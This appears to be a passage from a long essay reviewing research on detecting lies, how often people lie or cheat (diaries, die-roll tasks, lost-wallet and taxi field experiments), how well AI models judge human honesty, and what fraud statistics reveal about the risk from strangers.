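Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, argues from simulations that small samples and selective publication have inflated many of these small differences. A study that compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers must find a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. If the real difference is 0.10, the study can reach that threshold only by overestimating the difference by chance. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the average of the published results is too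 high.

The history of the field fits this argument. A 1981 meta-analysis put the difference in vocal pitch between lies and truths at 2.26, which would have made pitch an excellent cue to lying. By 2003 the estimate had fallen to 0.21. Levine likewise found that the most-studied cues tended to show the smallest differences.

Yet single experiments still find strong cues. In the average study, the measured cues together can correctly sort about 68% of statements as lies or truths. Levine attributes this to overfitting, adjusting a formula so closely to one set of recordings that it fails on the next. He and his colleagues ran into this problem when they trained people to use four cues that earlier research supported. The trained group did worse than people with no training, because three of the four cues pointed the wrong way in those recordings. The two speakers also differed from each other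 by as much as 2.72 standard deviations on a single cue, while no cue differed by more than 0.35 between their lies and their truths.

Leanne ten Brinke studied people who appeal in public for a missing relative and sometimes turn out to be the killer. A combination of facial expressions and tentative or sparse speech had once identified the liars with 90% accuracy, but it too failed when she tried it on new cases, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*.

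Levine suspects that a few very bad liars account for most of judges' success, and that judges' verdicts on most speakers are no better than chance. If 16% of liars always gave themselves away, and judges guessed at random about everyone else, accuracy on an even mix of lies and truths would be 54%. Some people have an honest manner and others don't, and this has little to do with whether they are telling the truth.

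### Questions, evidence and context

The experiments remove most of what people use to uncover lies outside the laboratory. People who describe a lie they discovered usually say they learned of it from a document, a third person's account or a confession, often weeks later, and rarely mention how the liar behaved at the time. Outside the laboratory, people can also consider motives, as jurors do when they discount an expert witness after learning what the witness was paid.

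Such information can be much stronger evidence than any behaviour. Suppose a man says he spent Tuesday evening at a cinema that was closed. If half of all liars would make this mistake, but only one honest person in 100 would misremember the day, the likelihood ratio is 50. If the chance that he was lying was 5% beforehand, it rises to about 72%. These figures are invented, but no change in his voice would give a ratio close to 50.

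Questions produce evidence like this only if a liar would answer them differently from an honest person. Levine reports that people who simply hear a speaker answer questions become more inclined to believe the answers, but no better at judging them. *Assessing lying about opinions* (Vrij, 2026) describes a technique in which an interviewer asks for someone's opinion and then asks them to play devil's advocate. An honest person gives a real opinion first and an artificial one second, while a liar does the reverse. The interviewer can then compare the two answers, assuming that people have more to say in support of what they really think.

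The most striking evidence for this approach comes from Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando's experiment in international airports. They trained security agents for two weeks, either to spot suspicious behaviour or to question passengers about the content of their stories, then sent mock passengers with false stories through the checks. Agents who looked for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of them, and agents who asked about content caught two thirds. These catch rates alone don't show how informative either method was, because the likelihood ratio also depends on the share of honest passengers the agents stopped. If the first group also stopped 3% of honest passengers, for example, their method gave no information.

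Bond and DePaulo were wary of such successes. They had seen many researchers correct a supposed flaw in the standard experiment, report accuracy of about 70%, and announce a discovery that random variation could explain. Their warning applies best to people who watch and listen without help. Good questions change the cues available, and Hartwig and Bond's analysis implies that improving the cues is the right approach, because judges already use the available ones fairly well. However, much of the evidence for questioning comes from Levine and his colleagues, and it would be more convincing if more came from researchers with no theory to defend.

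### Trustworthiness in faces

People form an impression of a stranger's trustworthiness almost as soon as they see the face. They also agree with one another, though less than average ratings suggest. *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces* (Rule, Krendl and colleagues, 2013) reports that the ratings of any two people correlated at only about 0.2. The average of 40 or 50 people's ratings is very stable because individual differences cancel out.

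Signalling theory gives little reason to expect these impressions to be accurate. The shape of a face is hard to fake, but it is a useful cue only if honest people are more likely than dishonest people to have honest-looking faces.

*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) reports two meta-analyses. In the first, people who looked more trustworthy tended to be more trustworthy, with a correlation of 0.14. If both qualities follow bell curves, dividing people into a more and a less trustworthy half by their faces would put 54% of them in the correct half. In the second, the people judging the faces did better than chance, with an effect size of 0.27. They were better at recognising aggressive or sexually unfaithful people than honest ones or those who would repay money. Foo and colleagues conclude that such modest accuracy is unlikely to be of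 practical use, and note that most of the studies are Western.

Rule and colleagues found no accuracy in judgments of trustworthiness from faces. They gave 46 students five minutes to answer test questions, offered $100 for the best score, and left each one alone with a kitchen timer while an experimenter watched through a one-way mirror behind a blind. Twenty-six of the students cheated by working after the timer rang. Fifty people at another university then rated the students' trustworthiness from photographs, and the ratings had essentially no relation to who had cheated (0.06). Their ratings of extraversion had some relation to the students' descriptions of themselves (0.30), and their ratings of intelligence to the students' test scores (0.28), so the raters were not simply careless. Corporate criminals also looked as trustworthy as other executives, and soldiers convicted of war crimes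 looked as trustworthy as military heroes.

However, the experiment used only 46 faces, too few to detect a weak relationship. A correlation of 0.06 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value from about −0.23 to 0.34, a range that includes Foo and colleagues' 0.14.

*Internalized Impressions* (Slepian and Ames, 2016) offers evidence that people who look trustworthy tend to be more honest. Ninety business students each played a card game face to face with ten classmates. A player drew a high or low card, privately chose whether to lie about it, and then spent two or three minutes trying to seem honest. Players earned 10 points if the classmate believed a truth and 20 if the classmate believed a lie. The classmate gained 10 points for believing a truth and lost 20 for believing a lie. Players told the truth 62% of the time, and those whose photographs looked more trustworthy to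 strangers told it more often, with a correlation of 0.22.

Slepian and Ames think that people with honest-looking faces are trusted throughout their lives, come to expect it, and behave accordingly. The players with such faces did expect more trust, and those who expected more trust planned to lie less and then lied less. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, and the players stated their plans just before the game. The link between faces and honesty was also barely statistically significant.

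The game shows that a weak cue can be worth using when the odds are already close to the threshold for trust. By Coleman's rule, a classmate should believe a player only if the odds of honesty exceed 2, because a mistake loses twice as many points as a correct guess earns. The average player's odds were about 1.7, so classmates who believed everyone lost points. For a player whose face looked more trustworthy than average by one standard deviation, the predicted rate of honesty was 70%, or odds of 2.3, and believing that player gained one point on average. An equally strong cue would raise the odds for the online seller who wanted a £2,000 deposit from 4.75 to about 6.7, still below the 10 the buyer needed.

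Researchers also dispute what people react to in a face. One theory, which Rule and colleagues describe, is that people mistake fixed features for expressions, so a neutral face that slightly resembles a smile looks trustworthy and one that resembles a scowl does not. The choice of photograph affects ratings as much as who is in it. Minor celebrities who had been arrested scored 3.1 out of 7 for trustworthiness in their police photographs and 4.0 in their publicity photographs, the same as winners of the Nobel Peace Prize. Slepian and Ames found evidence against the theory, because how happy or angry a neutral face looked did not predict the player's honesty, while having a babyish face did.

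Moving expressions are no more revealing. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges who saw only a silent face could not tell lies from truths, and neither could judges who saw only a body. This does not support Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen's 1969 proposal that liars control their faces well but give themselves away with their bodies. Judges were right 50.5% of the time with silent video overall, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both. They also did better with a written transcript than with silent video, which suggests that the little they learn comes from the words and the voice.

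### Experience, confidence, cynicism and acquaintance

Police officers, judges and psychiatrists meet more liars than most people do, but they seldom learn which of their judgements were wrong. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which experts and other people judged the same statements. The experts did worse by 0.025 standard deviations, a negligible difference. Across all the studies, experts judged 54.5% of statements correctly and others 53.3%, but adjusting for differences between the studies removed most of that gap. There was a clearer difference in how many speakers they believed, 52% for experts and 56% for others.

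Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reached the same conclusion from 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Confidence had no significant relation to accuracy in detecting lies, and neither did age, education or experience.

Average scores might hide a few people who are unusually good at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo looked for such people and found that the best scores, about 75%, were no higher than guessing would have produced. If 1,000 people tossed a coin to judge each of 16 statements, about 38 of them would get at least 12 right (75%), and a single test would make them look skilled.

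In *Not Pollyannas* (2010), Nancy Carter and Mark Weber found that trusting people detected lies better than distrustful people, although participants expected the opposite. The experiment was small and does not establish that trust improves judgement. In a related test, *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) reports no evidence that trusting and distrustful people differ in how they judge whether information is true.

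Suspicion changes the kind of mistakes people make. In Bond and DePaulo's data, groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy on the two. Training has a similar effect. In one meta-analysis that Levine cites, it raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55% and lowered accuracy on truths from 58% to 56%. That raises overall accuracy by two percentage points when half the statements are lies, but would lower it from nearly 58% to 56% when only 5% are. In another experiment, people who learned deliberately useless cues scored 56% and those who learned cues chosen to fit the recordings scored 58%, so part of the benefit of training may come from paying closer attention.

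Familiarity with a speaker helps people detect lies a little. In 21 comparisons, judges who had already seen the speaker averaged 56% accuracy, compared with 52% for judges who had not. Most of the judges in the first group had only watched earlier footage of the speaker. When researchers tested people who had known each other for a long time, accuracy was still within a few points of 50%. Familiarity also makes people more reluctant to suspect someone of lying, which may offset what they learn about the person's habits.

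The advantage of dealing with acquaintances must therefore come mostly from their track record and from how people treat those they know, rather than from their faces and voices. In Slepian and Ames's game, players lied less to classmates they knew well.

### AI models as judges of people

A machine that judges people from the same recordings has the same weak cues, unless it can find some that people miss. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, judged whether people were lying. Its best score was 57.7%, on statements about the speakers' feelings towards friends. In interviews about cheating, it classified more than three quarters of the people as cheats and liars. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* gives its worst score as 15.9%,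 on interviews with a realistic share of liars. Human judges score above 70% on such interviews. Park and Levine's formula explains that a score can fall so far below 50% because most of the people were honest and the model classified most of them as liars.

Later models made the opposite mistake and believed too many statements. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) reports that models built to reason step by step believed fewer statements than other models, but more than people do. Several of them, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were good at recognising truths but poor at recognising lies. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best AI models can now judge honesty.

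*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared how AI models and about 1,000 people decided how far to trust invented characters, for instance as babysitters or borrowers. The study included more than 43,000 simulated decisions, according to Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026). Both the models and the people favoured competence, integrity and benevolence, but the models applied these criteria more rigidly and to greater extremes. When two characters differed only in age, religion or gender, the models often treated them differently, especially where money was involved, and these biases were stronger and more systematic than people's. Different models also disagreed about the same character. Because the characters were invented, there were no correct answers to check the judgements against, so the experiment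 measured what the models respond to and not how accurate they are.

A biased judge does more harm when it is consistent, because every applicant faces the same bias, whereas the errors of many human judges partly cancel out. Screening large numbers of people also produces many false alarms when few of them are lying. Suppose an AI system catches 70% of liars and clears 70% of honest people, which is much better than the average human judge. If an airport used it on 10,000 travellers, 10 of whom were lying, it would flag 7 of the liars and 2,997 honest travellers. A more capable system could do better by checking a traveller's story against records or by asking a question whose answer it can verify. Reading the same minute of film more skilfully would help only as much as the cues in it allow.

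## Diaries, games and field experiments on how honest people are

If a stranger's face and voice barely change the odds that he is lying, a judgement about him depends mostly on the base rate. Several earlier examples used an invented figure of 5%. Researchers have looked for real figures by asking people how often they lie, paying them in ways that reward cheating, and leaving them in charge of someone else's property.

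### How often people say they lie

For years the standard estimate was that people lie once or twice a day. It came from a 1996 study in which Bella DePaulo and her colleagues had 77 students and 70 other people keep diaries for a week. The students recorded about two lies a day and the others about one.

For *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster asked 1,000 American adults how many times they had intentionally tried to mislead someone in the past 24 hours. The question appeared in an online survey, between questions about consumer products. The average was 1.65 lies, in line with the diaries, but 60% of people reported none and about 5% told half of the lies reported.

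The average describes most people poorly because a few people told so many of the lies. The 53 most prolific liars told nearly 16 lies each, while everyone else averaged about 0.9. The researchers excluded one more person, who claimed 134 lies, because a statistical test showed that answer to be too extreme to be plausible. Including it would have raised the average for the whole sample to 1.80.

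People who tell no lies on one day may still lie on another. When Serota and colleagues repeated the survey with 225 students, 71% admitted to a lie in the past day and 92% to one in the past week. The base rate a listener needs is the share of what people say that is dishonest, which a count of lies per day doesn't measure.

In a later diary study, Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan had 632 people report their lies every day for 91 days (University of Alabama at Birmingham, 2021). The participants recorded 116,366 lies, or about two per person per day. Lies made up 7% of their communication, and almost 90% of the lies were minor, so fewer than one communication in 100 contained a serious lie. About three quarters of the participants consistently told between zero and two lies a day, while the top 1% told more than 15. The researchers recruited people by offering course credit, and younger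 people report more lies than older ones, so 7% may be too high for adults in general.

Lasting differences between people explained 58% of the variation in how much they lied. The rest came from people lying more on some days than on others. A person's track record therefore helps predict their everyday lying, but a usually honest person can still have a day with many reasons to lie.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. Serota and Levine (2014), in *A Few Prolific Liars*, reanalysed a poll of 2,980 British adults commissioned by London's Science Museum. Only a quarter said they told no white lies on an average day. The poll asked for a typical number per day, so someone who lies every other day had to answer 0 or 1, whereas the American survey would have reached half of such people on a day when they told no lies. Big lies made up a fifth of the British total, about twice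 the share in the diaries, but the poll let respondents decide which lies were big. In Britain too, a few people told a large share of the lies. Just under 10% told five or more a day, and their lies made up about 43% of the total.

### Whether people are honest about lying

All these figures come from asking people how much they lie, and some may have answered falsely. Rony Halevy, Shaul Shalvi and Bruno Verschuere checked such answers against behaviour. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Many liars prove honest about their dishonesty* (2013), they surveyed 527 students, of whom 41% reported no lies in the past day and 5% reported 40% of all the lies. They then invited the students to roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Cheating could not be proved for any one student, but those who had admitted to more lies also reported higher numbers (a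 correlation of 0.39).

In *Being honest about dishonesty*, Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere also found that frequent liars had more psychopathic tendencies, which may explain why they admit to lying so readily. Their check supports using self-reports to rank people by honesty, but not to estimate how much they lie. If everyone admitted to half of their lies, the correlation would be the same, but the true rate would be double the reported one. Even then, only about 14% of the diarists' communication would have been dishonest.

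As another check, Serota and colleagues asked students how many lies other people had told them in the past day. The average was 2.8, compared with the 2.3 they admitted to telling. This suggests mild under-reporting, though people can count only the lies they noticed or suspected. The students also guessed that 76% of American adults lie on a given day. The researchers were reassured that this was close to the 71% of students who had lied, but the question was about adults, and only 40% of adults in the national survey had admitted to lying. Either adults under-report a great deal or students overestimate how many adults lie.

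### Truth-default theory and its critics

According to Levine's truth-default theory, people normally accept what they hear without considering whether it might be a lie. They consider it only when something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from someone else. If the trigger is strong enough, they look for evidence of a lie, and go back to believing if they find none.

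The theory treats believing people as sensible because lies are rare. If 7% of statements are lies, someone who believes everything is right 93% of the time, far more often than the average judge in the laboratory would be. But if the harm from one mistake outweighs the benefit of about 13 correct judgements, believing everything does more harm than good. Mistakes are rarely that harmful in small talk, but they can easily be when someone asks for money.

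In support of the theory, David Clare and Levine reported in 2019 that people who watched others speak and wrote down their thoughts rarely mentioned honesty unless the researchers had raised the subject.

The main weakness of believing strangers by default is that a few liars can make most of the approaches, which is roughly how organised fraud works. Suppose one person in 100 is a swindler who approaches 200 strangers a day, and the other 99 approach one each. The swindler then makes 200 of the 299 approaches. Someone who believes the next stranger who approaches her because 99% of people are honest will be wrong about two times in three.

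Levine can answer that an unexpected request for money should itself trigger suspicion. That helps only if the listener recognises the trigger, and a practised liar will try not to provide one. Serota and colleagues suspect that prolific liars are mostly people with an unusually honest manner, because people who lie badly learn not to lie. If they are right, lies are even harder to catch outside the laboratory than inside it.

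Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and their colleagues object that people check what they are told much more than the theory allows. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) they argue that if listeners were easy to mislead, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Since people still listen to one another, they must have ways to protect themselves. Listeners compare what they hear with what they already believe, and they keep track of who is competent and who means well. Sperber and his colleagues compare this with walking down a crowded street, where people hardly seem to watch one another but step aside at once if someone moves oddly. People may therefore seem to believe by default when they have made many quick checks and found nothing wrong.

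Truth-default theory and Sperber and Mercier's account predict nearly the same behaviour in ordinary conversation. Truth-default theory also requires some checking, because a listener can't notice that a story contradicts the facts without comparing them. The theories differ on how much checking happens before suspicion begins. Clare and Levine's experiment can't settle this, because the checks Sperber and Mercier propose need not be conscious. Their account has the advantage of covering competence as well as honesty. For example, a man may ignore his brother-in-law's advice on shares without ever doubting that he is sincere.

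This kind of vigilance depends on what the listener knows. A bank customer who doesn't know how banks handle fraud has little to compare the caller's story with, so she may check it and find nothing wrong.

### Trust games and cheating tasks

People's behavior when honesty costs them money is better evidence of how honest they are than what they say about themselves. In the most common experiment, the trust game, one player receives some money and may send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the stranger may return any amount of it. The two never meet, and they play only once. If everyone were selfish, the stranger would return nothing, and the first player, expecting this, would send nothing.

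Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, combined 162 versions of this experiment, with more than 23,000 participants in total. Players typically send about half of their money, and strangers return a little more than a third of what they receive. If a player sends $5, the stranger receives $15 and returns a little more than $5 on average, so trusting a stranger in this game does little better than break even.

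That result depends heavily on how the experimenters set up the game. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis of 84 versions, Johnson and Mislin attributed about 40% of the variation in trust and 30% of the variation in trustworthiness to differences in procedure. For example, the number by which the experimenter multiplies the money affects how much people give back. The games show that many people will honour a stranger's trust at some cost to themselves, but not what share of strangers would do so elsewhere.

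Cheating tasks measure honesty without a partner. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2012), in *Lies in Disguise*, introduced the private die roll that Halevy and colleagues later used. They estimated that 39% of people were completely honest and about 20% lied as much as they could. They could estimate the honest share without identifying individual liars because nobody has a reason to falsely report the lowest-paying number. If everyone were honest, one person in six (16.7%) would report it. If only 6.5% do, about 39% of the people who rolled it must have told the truth.

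Most of the others seem to have lied by less than they could have, perhaps claiming the second-best number. *Honest Lies* offers an explanation. In that experiment, 95% of participants gave up something to look honest, but only 44% showed any preference for honesty itself, and once people had established an honest appearance, they cheated as much as possible. If so, people often tell modest lies to look honest. Because nearly all participants gave up something to look honest, an honest appearance also does little to distinguish honest people.

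*The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, combined 565 experiments with 44,050 choices, including die rolls, coin flips, number puzzles and games in which one player can mislead another. It found that the amount of dishonesty depended on the task. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying* quotes Hertwig as saying that dishonesty is not simply a characteristic of individuals. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that even the coin-flip studies differ too much to combine meaningfully. This criticism seems right if the aim is a base rate of cheating, because the average would depend on which temptations researchers happened to choose, and nobody chose them to resemble those of ordinary life.

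### Taxi drivers and lost wallets

Field experiments avoid some of these problems because participants don't know that anyone is studying them. In *Honesty in the City*, Dufwenberg, Feldman and colleagues (2022) reversed the usual taxi problem by testing the drivers. A research assistant in Mexico City stopped a cab, asked the driver to take a CD to a friend six miles away, and paid in advance. The driver worked for himself in a city with more than 100,000 licensed taxis, so he could have thrown the CD away and kept the fare with almost no chance of meeting the customer again.

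Of 81 drivers who took the job in 2011, 80 delivered the CD. The one failure came from a driver whose price the researchers had accepted at once, although they had expected drivers to be less reliable after haggling. In 2022 they returned to see whether dishonest drivers had stayed in the street trade after ride-hailing apps began to track cars. All 32 drivers delivered a USB stick. With one failure in 113, the true failure rate on such errands could still be as high as about 5%.

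The drivers were less honest about the fare. In up to 26 of the 113 trips, the driver asked the friend for more money, sometimes by claiming that nobody had paid him. The dishonesty rate was therefore about 1% for stealing and up to 23% for overcharging. A CD is of little use to a driver, so the study doesn't show what drivers would have done with something more useful to them, such as a laptop.

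*Civic honesty around the globe*, by Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, reports the largest field experiment on honesty. Research assistants took 17,303 "lost" wallets into banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 40 countries, handed them to an employee at the counter, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent case that held a key, a grocery list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers waited up to 100 days to see whether anyone wrote to the owner.

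Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets containing $94.15, and the rate rose again. They then asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading economists to predict the results for the United States.

| Money in the wallet | Wallets reported in the three countries | The public's prediction | The economists' prediction |
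|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

People expected employees to be less likely to report a lost wallet if it held more money, but they were more likely to. Cohn and colleagues found no sign that security cameras, witnesses, lost-property laws or hopes of a reward explained the result. The wallets the researchers collected still held more than 98% of their money, so employees weren't reporting wallets and keeping the cash. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it had more money in it. Concern for the owner also mattered, since the reporting rate was 9 percentage points higher for wallets with a key, which is useless to anyone else, than for those without one.

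Honesty with small sums is still weak evidence of honesty with large ones. The largest sum here was less than $100, and at some point the temptation presumably becomes stronger than the discomfort of feeling like a thief.

The share of wallets reported ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, but some employees who sent no email may have been keeping the wallet safe for its owner. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and also checked whether they could recover the wallets, they found much more honesty than the emails alone had suggested. They attribute the difference to collectivism. Their statistical case for this is weak, but counting only emails can still miss honest behaviour. Scientific American also points out that the original study cannot show what happens when a passer-by finds a wallet in the street. Receptionists are at work, represent an employer,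 and deal with the public as part of their job.

### Why people underestimate strangers

The World Happiness Report (2025) concludes that people are far too pessimistic about one another. It compares the results of Cohn and colleagues' wallet experiment with a 2019 poll that asked people how likely a stranger would be to return their wallet, and finds that the actual rate was 1.8 times the expected one. But people in the poll could only answer "not at all", "somewhat" or "very" likely, which the researchers scored as 0, 50% and 100%. If everyone had answered "somewhat likely" and meant 70%, the expected rate would still have been 50%. In the predictions given as percentages, people were too optimistic about empty wallets and too pessimistic only about the fullest ones.

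Stronger evidence that people are too pessimistic about strangers comes from Toronto, where people put the chance of getting a wallet back from a stranger at 23%, but more than 80% of the wallets that researchers dropped there came back. People do seem to know where honesty is more common. Expected and actual returns correlated fairly closely (0.62) across the 40-country study, and both were well above average in the three Nordic countries.

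Fetchenhauer and Dunning think people remain too pessimistic because, like taxi drivers who turn honest passengers away, they never find out that they were wrong.

Experience corrects people who think too well of strangers more reliably than people who think too badly of them. Suppose 80% of strangers are honest, and a woman will deal with strangers only if she thinks at least 60% of them are. If she starts by believing that 90% are honest, she will deal with many strangers, and experience will bring her estimate down towards 80%. If she starts at 50%, she will deal with none and stay at 50%. She can also start at 70%, meet two cheats in a row, and stop dealing with strangers too early.

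In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning showed participants short videos of people and asked them to decide whether to trust each one in a game played for money. Participants underestimated how many were trustworthy, even when the researchers paid them for accurate estimates. Some then learned what every person in the videos had done, including those they had refused to trust. Others learned only about the people they had trusted, as in ordinary life, and a third group learned nothing. Those who learned about everyone became less cynical than the other two groups.

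The experiment shows that complete feedback reduces cynicism and that the partial feedback people get in ordinary life does not. Participants were already cynical when the experiment began, so it doesn't show where their cynicism came from. Partial feedback could have caused it, but so could news reports of crime or warnings from parents.

Such cynicism is compatible with truth bias because the two concern different judgements. Believing a remark in conversation usually requires no decision and carries little risk, whereas asking someone what share of strangers would cheat her makes her think about cheats.

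### What surveys of trust measure

The best-known survey question on trust is whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful in dealing with them. In 2023–24, 34% of Americans said most people can be trusted, compared with 46% in a similar survey in 1972, according to the Pew Research Center.

In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues compared answers to such questions with the lost-wallet results. Countries where more people say that most people can be trusted had clearly higher reporting rates, so the answers reflect real differences between countries. A similar question, about how far people assume that others have only the best intentions, did not predict the wallet results, possibly because it asks about motives. A hotel clerk can return a wallet because keeping it would feel like theft, without having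 the best intentions towards anyone.

A pattern across countries doesn't show that any one person's answer is accurate, or that two people who give the same answer mean the same thing. Someone can also agree with both options in the standard question. If the car buyer thinks that nine people in ten are honest, she believes that most people can be trusted. But odds of 9 to 1 are lower than the 10 to 1 she needed before paying her £2,000 deposit, so she also has good reason to be very careful. Her answer might depend on whether she was thinking of conversations or deposits.

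A respondent's answer also depends on whom she counts as "most people". In 2011 Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel compared answers to the standard trust question with answers about specific groups, such as neighbours and people met for the first time. In rich Western countries, "most people" generally meant a wide circle that included strangers. In countries such as China and Thailand, it meant a narrower circle, closer to the people respondents already knew, so a high score there is weaker evidence of trust in strangers.

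## What fraud statistics show about the risk from strangers

In the wallet and taxi experiments, a researcher approached a stranger who had no plan to cheat anyone. Fraudsters pick their victims and usually make the first approach, so those experiments are poor evidence about them. Better evidence comes from complaints to authorities, surveys of victims, and audits or payment records, though each of these misses much fraud.

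### Complaints, surveys and audits

Complaints come from people who noticed a fraud, thought it worth reporting and knew where to report it. Because complaints arrive quickly and in large numbers, they are useful for spotting a new kind of scam. They can't show how common fraud is, because nobody knows how many victims didn't report it. Many complainants also lost nothing. The FTC (2025) counted 421,031 fraud reports from people aged 60 and over in 2024, of which only 109,580 mentioned a loss.

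A survey of a random sample also reaches victims who never complained, so it can estimate how many people fall victim in a year. But it still misses victims who don't know they were defrauded, don't remember it or won't admit it. In a 2003 AARP survey of known victims, half of the lottery-scam victims and 77% of the investment-fraud victims did not mention paying any money when asked about such schemes.

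Audits depend less on victims because they can find fraud that nobody reported. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, checks a random sample of welfare benefit claims. A bank can use its payment records to work out what share of transfers were fraudulent, because it knows how many its customers made. But if a fraudster persuades a customer to make the transfer herself, it looks genuine to the bank until she reports it.

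Industry records also cover only the firms that share them. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, sent about 1 million fraud reports to the national reporting service in the year to June 2026, 79% more than the year before. The Office for National Statistics attributes the rise mainly to greater participation by UK Finance's members. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports that Cifas, a fraud-prevention body, received a record 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026. Changes in Cifas's membership can also affect its count.

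### American complaints in 2025

Americans filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Reported losses have risen by nearly 430% since 2020, largely because many more people report losing $100,000 or more.

Impostor scams were the most common type, with over 1 million reports, but investment scams cost victims more than twice as much, at $7.9 billion, or about half of all reported losses. Among scammers posing as businesses, those who claimed to be from a bank took the most money, and the FTC notes that victims' losses were often limited only by the funds they had available.

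Only 58% of the reports specified how the scammer made contact. Text messages were the most common method, with 411,424 reports and a median loss of $1,000, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*. Email was second, with a median loss of $415. Phone calls were less common but had a median loss of $1,835. Social media scams had the largest total losses, at over $2 billion. Reported losses to these scams were eight times higher than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher*.

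The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. This total can't be added to the FTC's because the two overlap. The FBI total also includes business losses and crimes such as hacking and extortion. Fraud accounted for 452,868 of the complaints and $17.7 billion of the losses. The table uses figures from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), and the average loss is calculated from them.

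| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8,649 million | $118,500 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2,135 million | $44,700 |
| Posing as a government official | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Hijacked or faked business email | 24,768 | $3,047 million | $123,000 |
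| Romance and other confidence scams | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |

Phishing, in which scammers pose as a real company and send messages asking for passwords or card details, produced the most complaints but only 1% of the losses. The number of complaints is the better guide to which scam a person is most likely to meet, but the losses matter more to someone worried about her savings.

### Correcting for fraud that nobody reports

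Most fraud victims never complain to an authority. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used three FTC surveys and found that about 45% of victims complained to anyone other than family and friends. Only 4.8% complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles complaints about companies. The US Justice Department estimated in 2015 that 15% of fraud victims report the crime to law enforcement.

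Dividing reported losses by the share of victims who report gives a reliable estimate of total losses only if people who lose a little and people who lose a lot are equally likely to report. In an invented example, 100 people lose $100,000 each and half of them report it, while 10,000 people lose $100 each and 2% report it. True losses are $11 million, and reported losses are about $5 million. Only 250 of the 10,100 victims, or 2.5%, reported, so dividing by that share gives about $200 million, roughly 18 times the true figure.

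Victims seem more likely to report fraud when they lose more. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, the economist Devesh Raval matched the customer records of companies in nine fraud cases with complaints about the same companies. As few as one in 2,500 victims complained when the average loss was $40 to $90, compared with closer to one in 10 when losses were much larger.

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2024 at $119 billion or more, compared with the FBI's figure of $16.6 billion. The Federation's estimate for 2025 is $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is 7.1 times the FBI's total, and the Federation's estimate for cryptocurrency fraud is also 7.1 times the FBI's. The Federation therefore seems to have used one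 multiplier throughout, which assumes that victims report 14% of losses whatever the crime.

Older adults reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC estimates that they lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. The range is wide because little is known about how often people report large losses. For all consumers, the FTC's highest estimate is $195.9 billion. Raval's results are a reason to prefer the lower figures, though they cover only nine cases, and some people who lose their life savings are too ashamed to tell anyone.

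Even the reported total is uncertain. Federal agencies have no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of how many there are, according to *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits those agencies for Congress. The FBI's complaint form has no field for marking a complaint as a scam.

### The yearly chance of becoming a victim

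The Crime Survey for England and Wales includes frauds that victims never reported. Interviewers visit a random sample of households and ask about the past 12 months. From their answers, the ONS estimates that there were 4.5 million frauds against people aged 16 and over in the year to June 2026. The national reporting service received 348,944 reports directly, about one for every 13 estimated frauds.

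That age group has roughly 49 million people, so the survey implies about 9 frauds a year for every 100 people. The share of people who became victims must be somewhat lower, because some were victims more than once.

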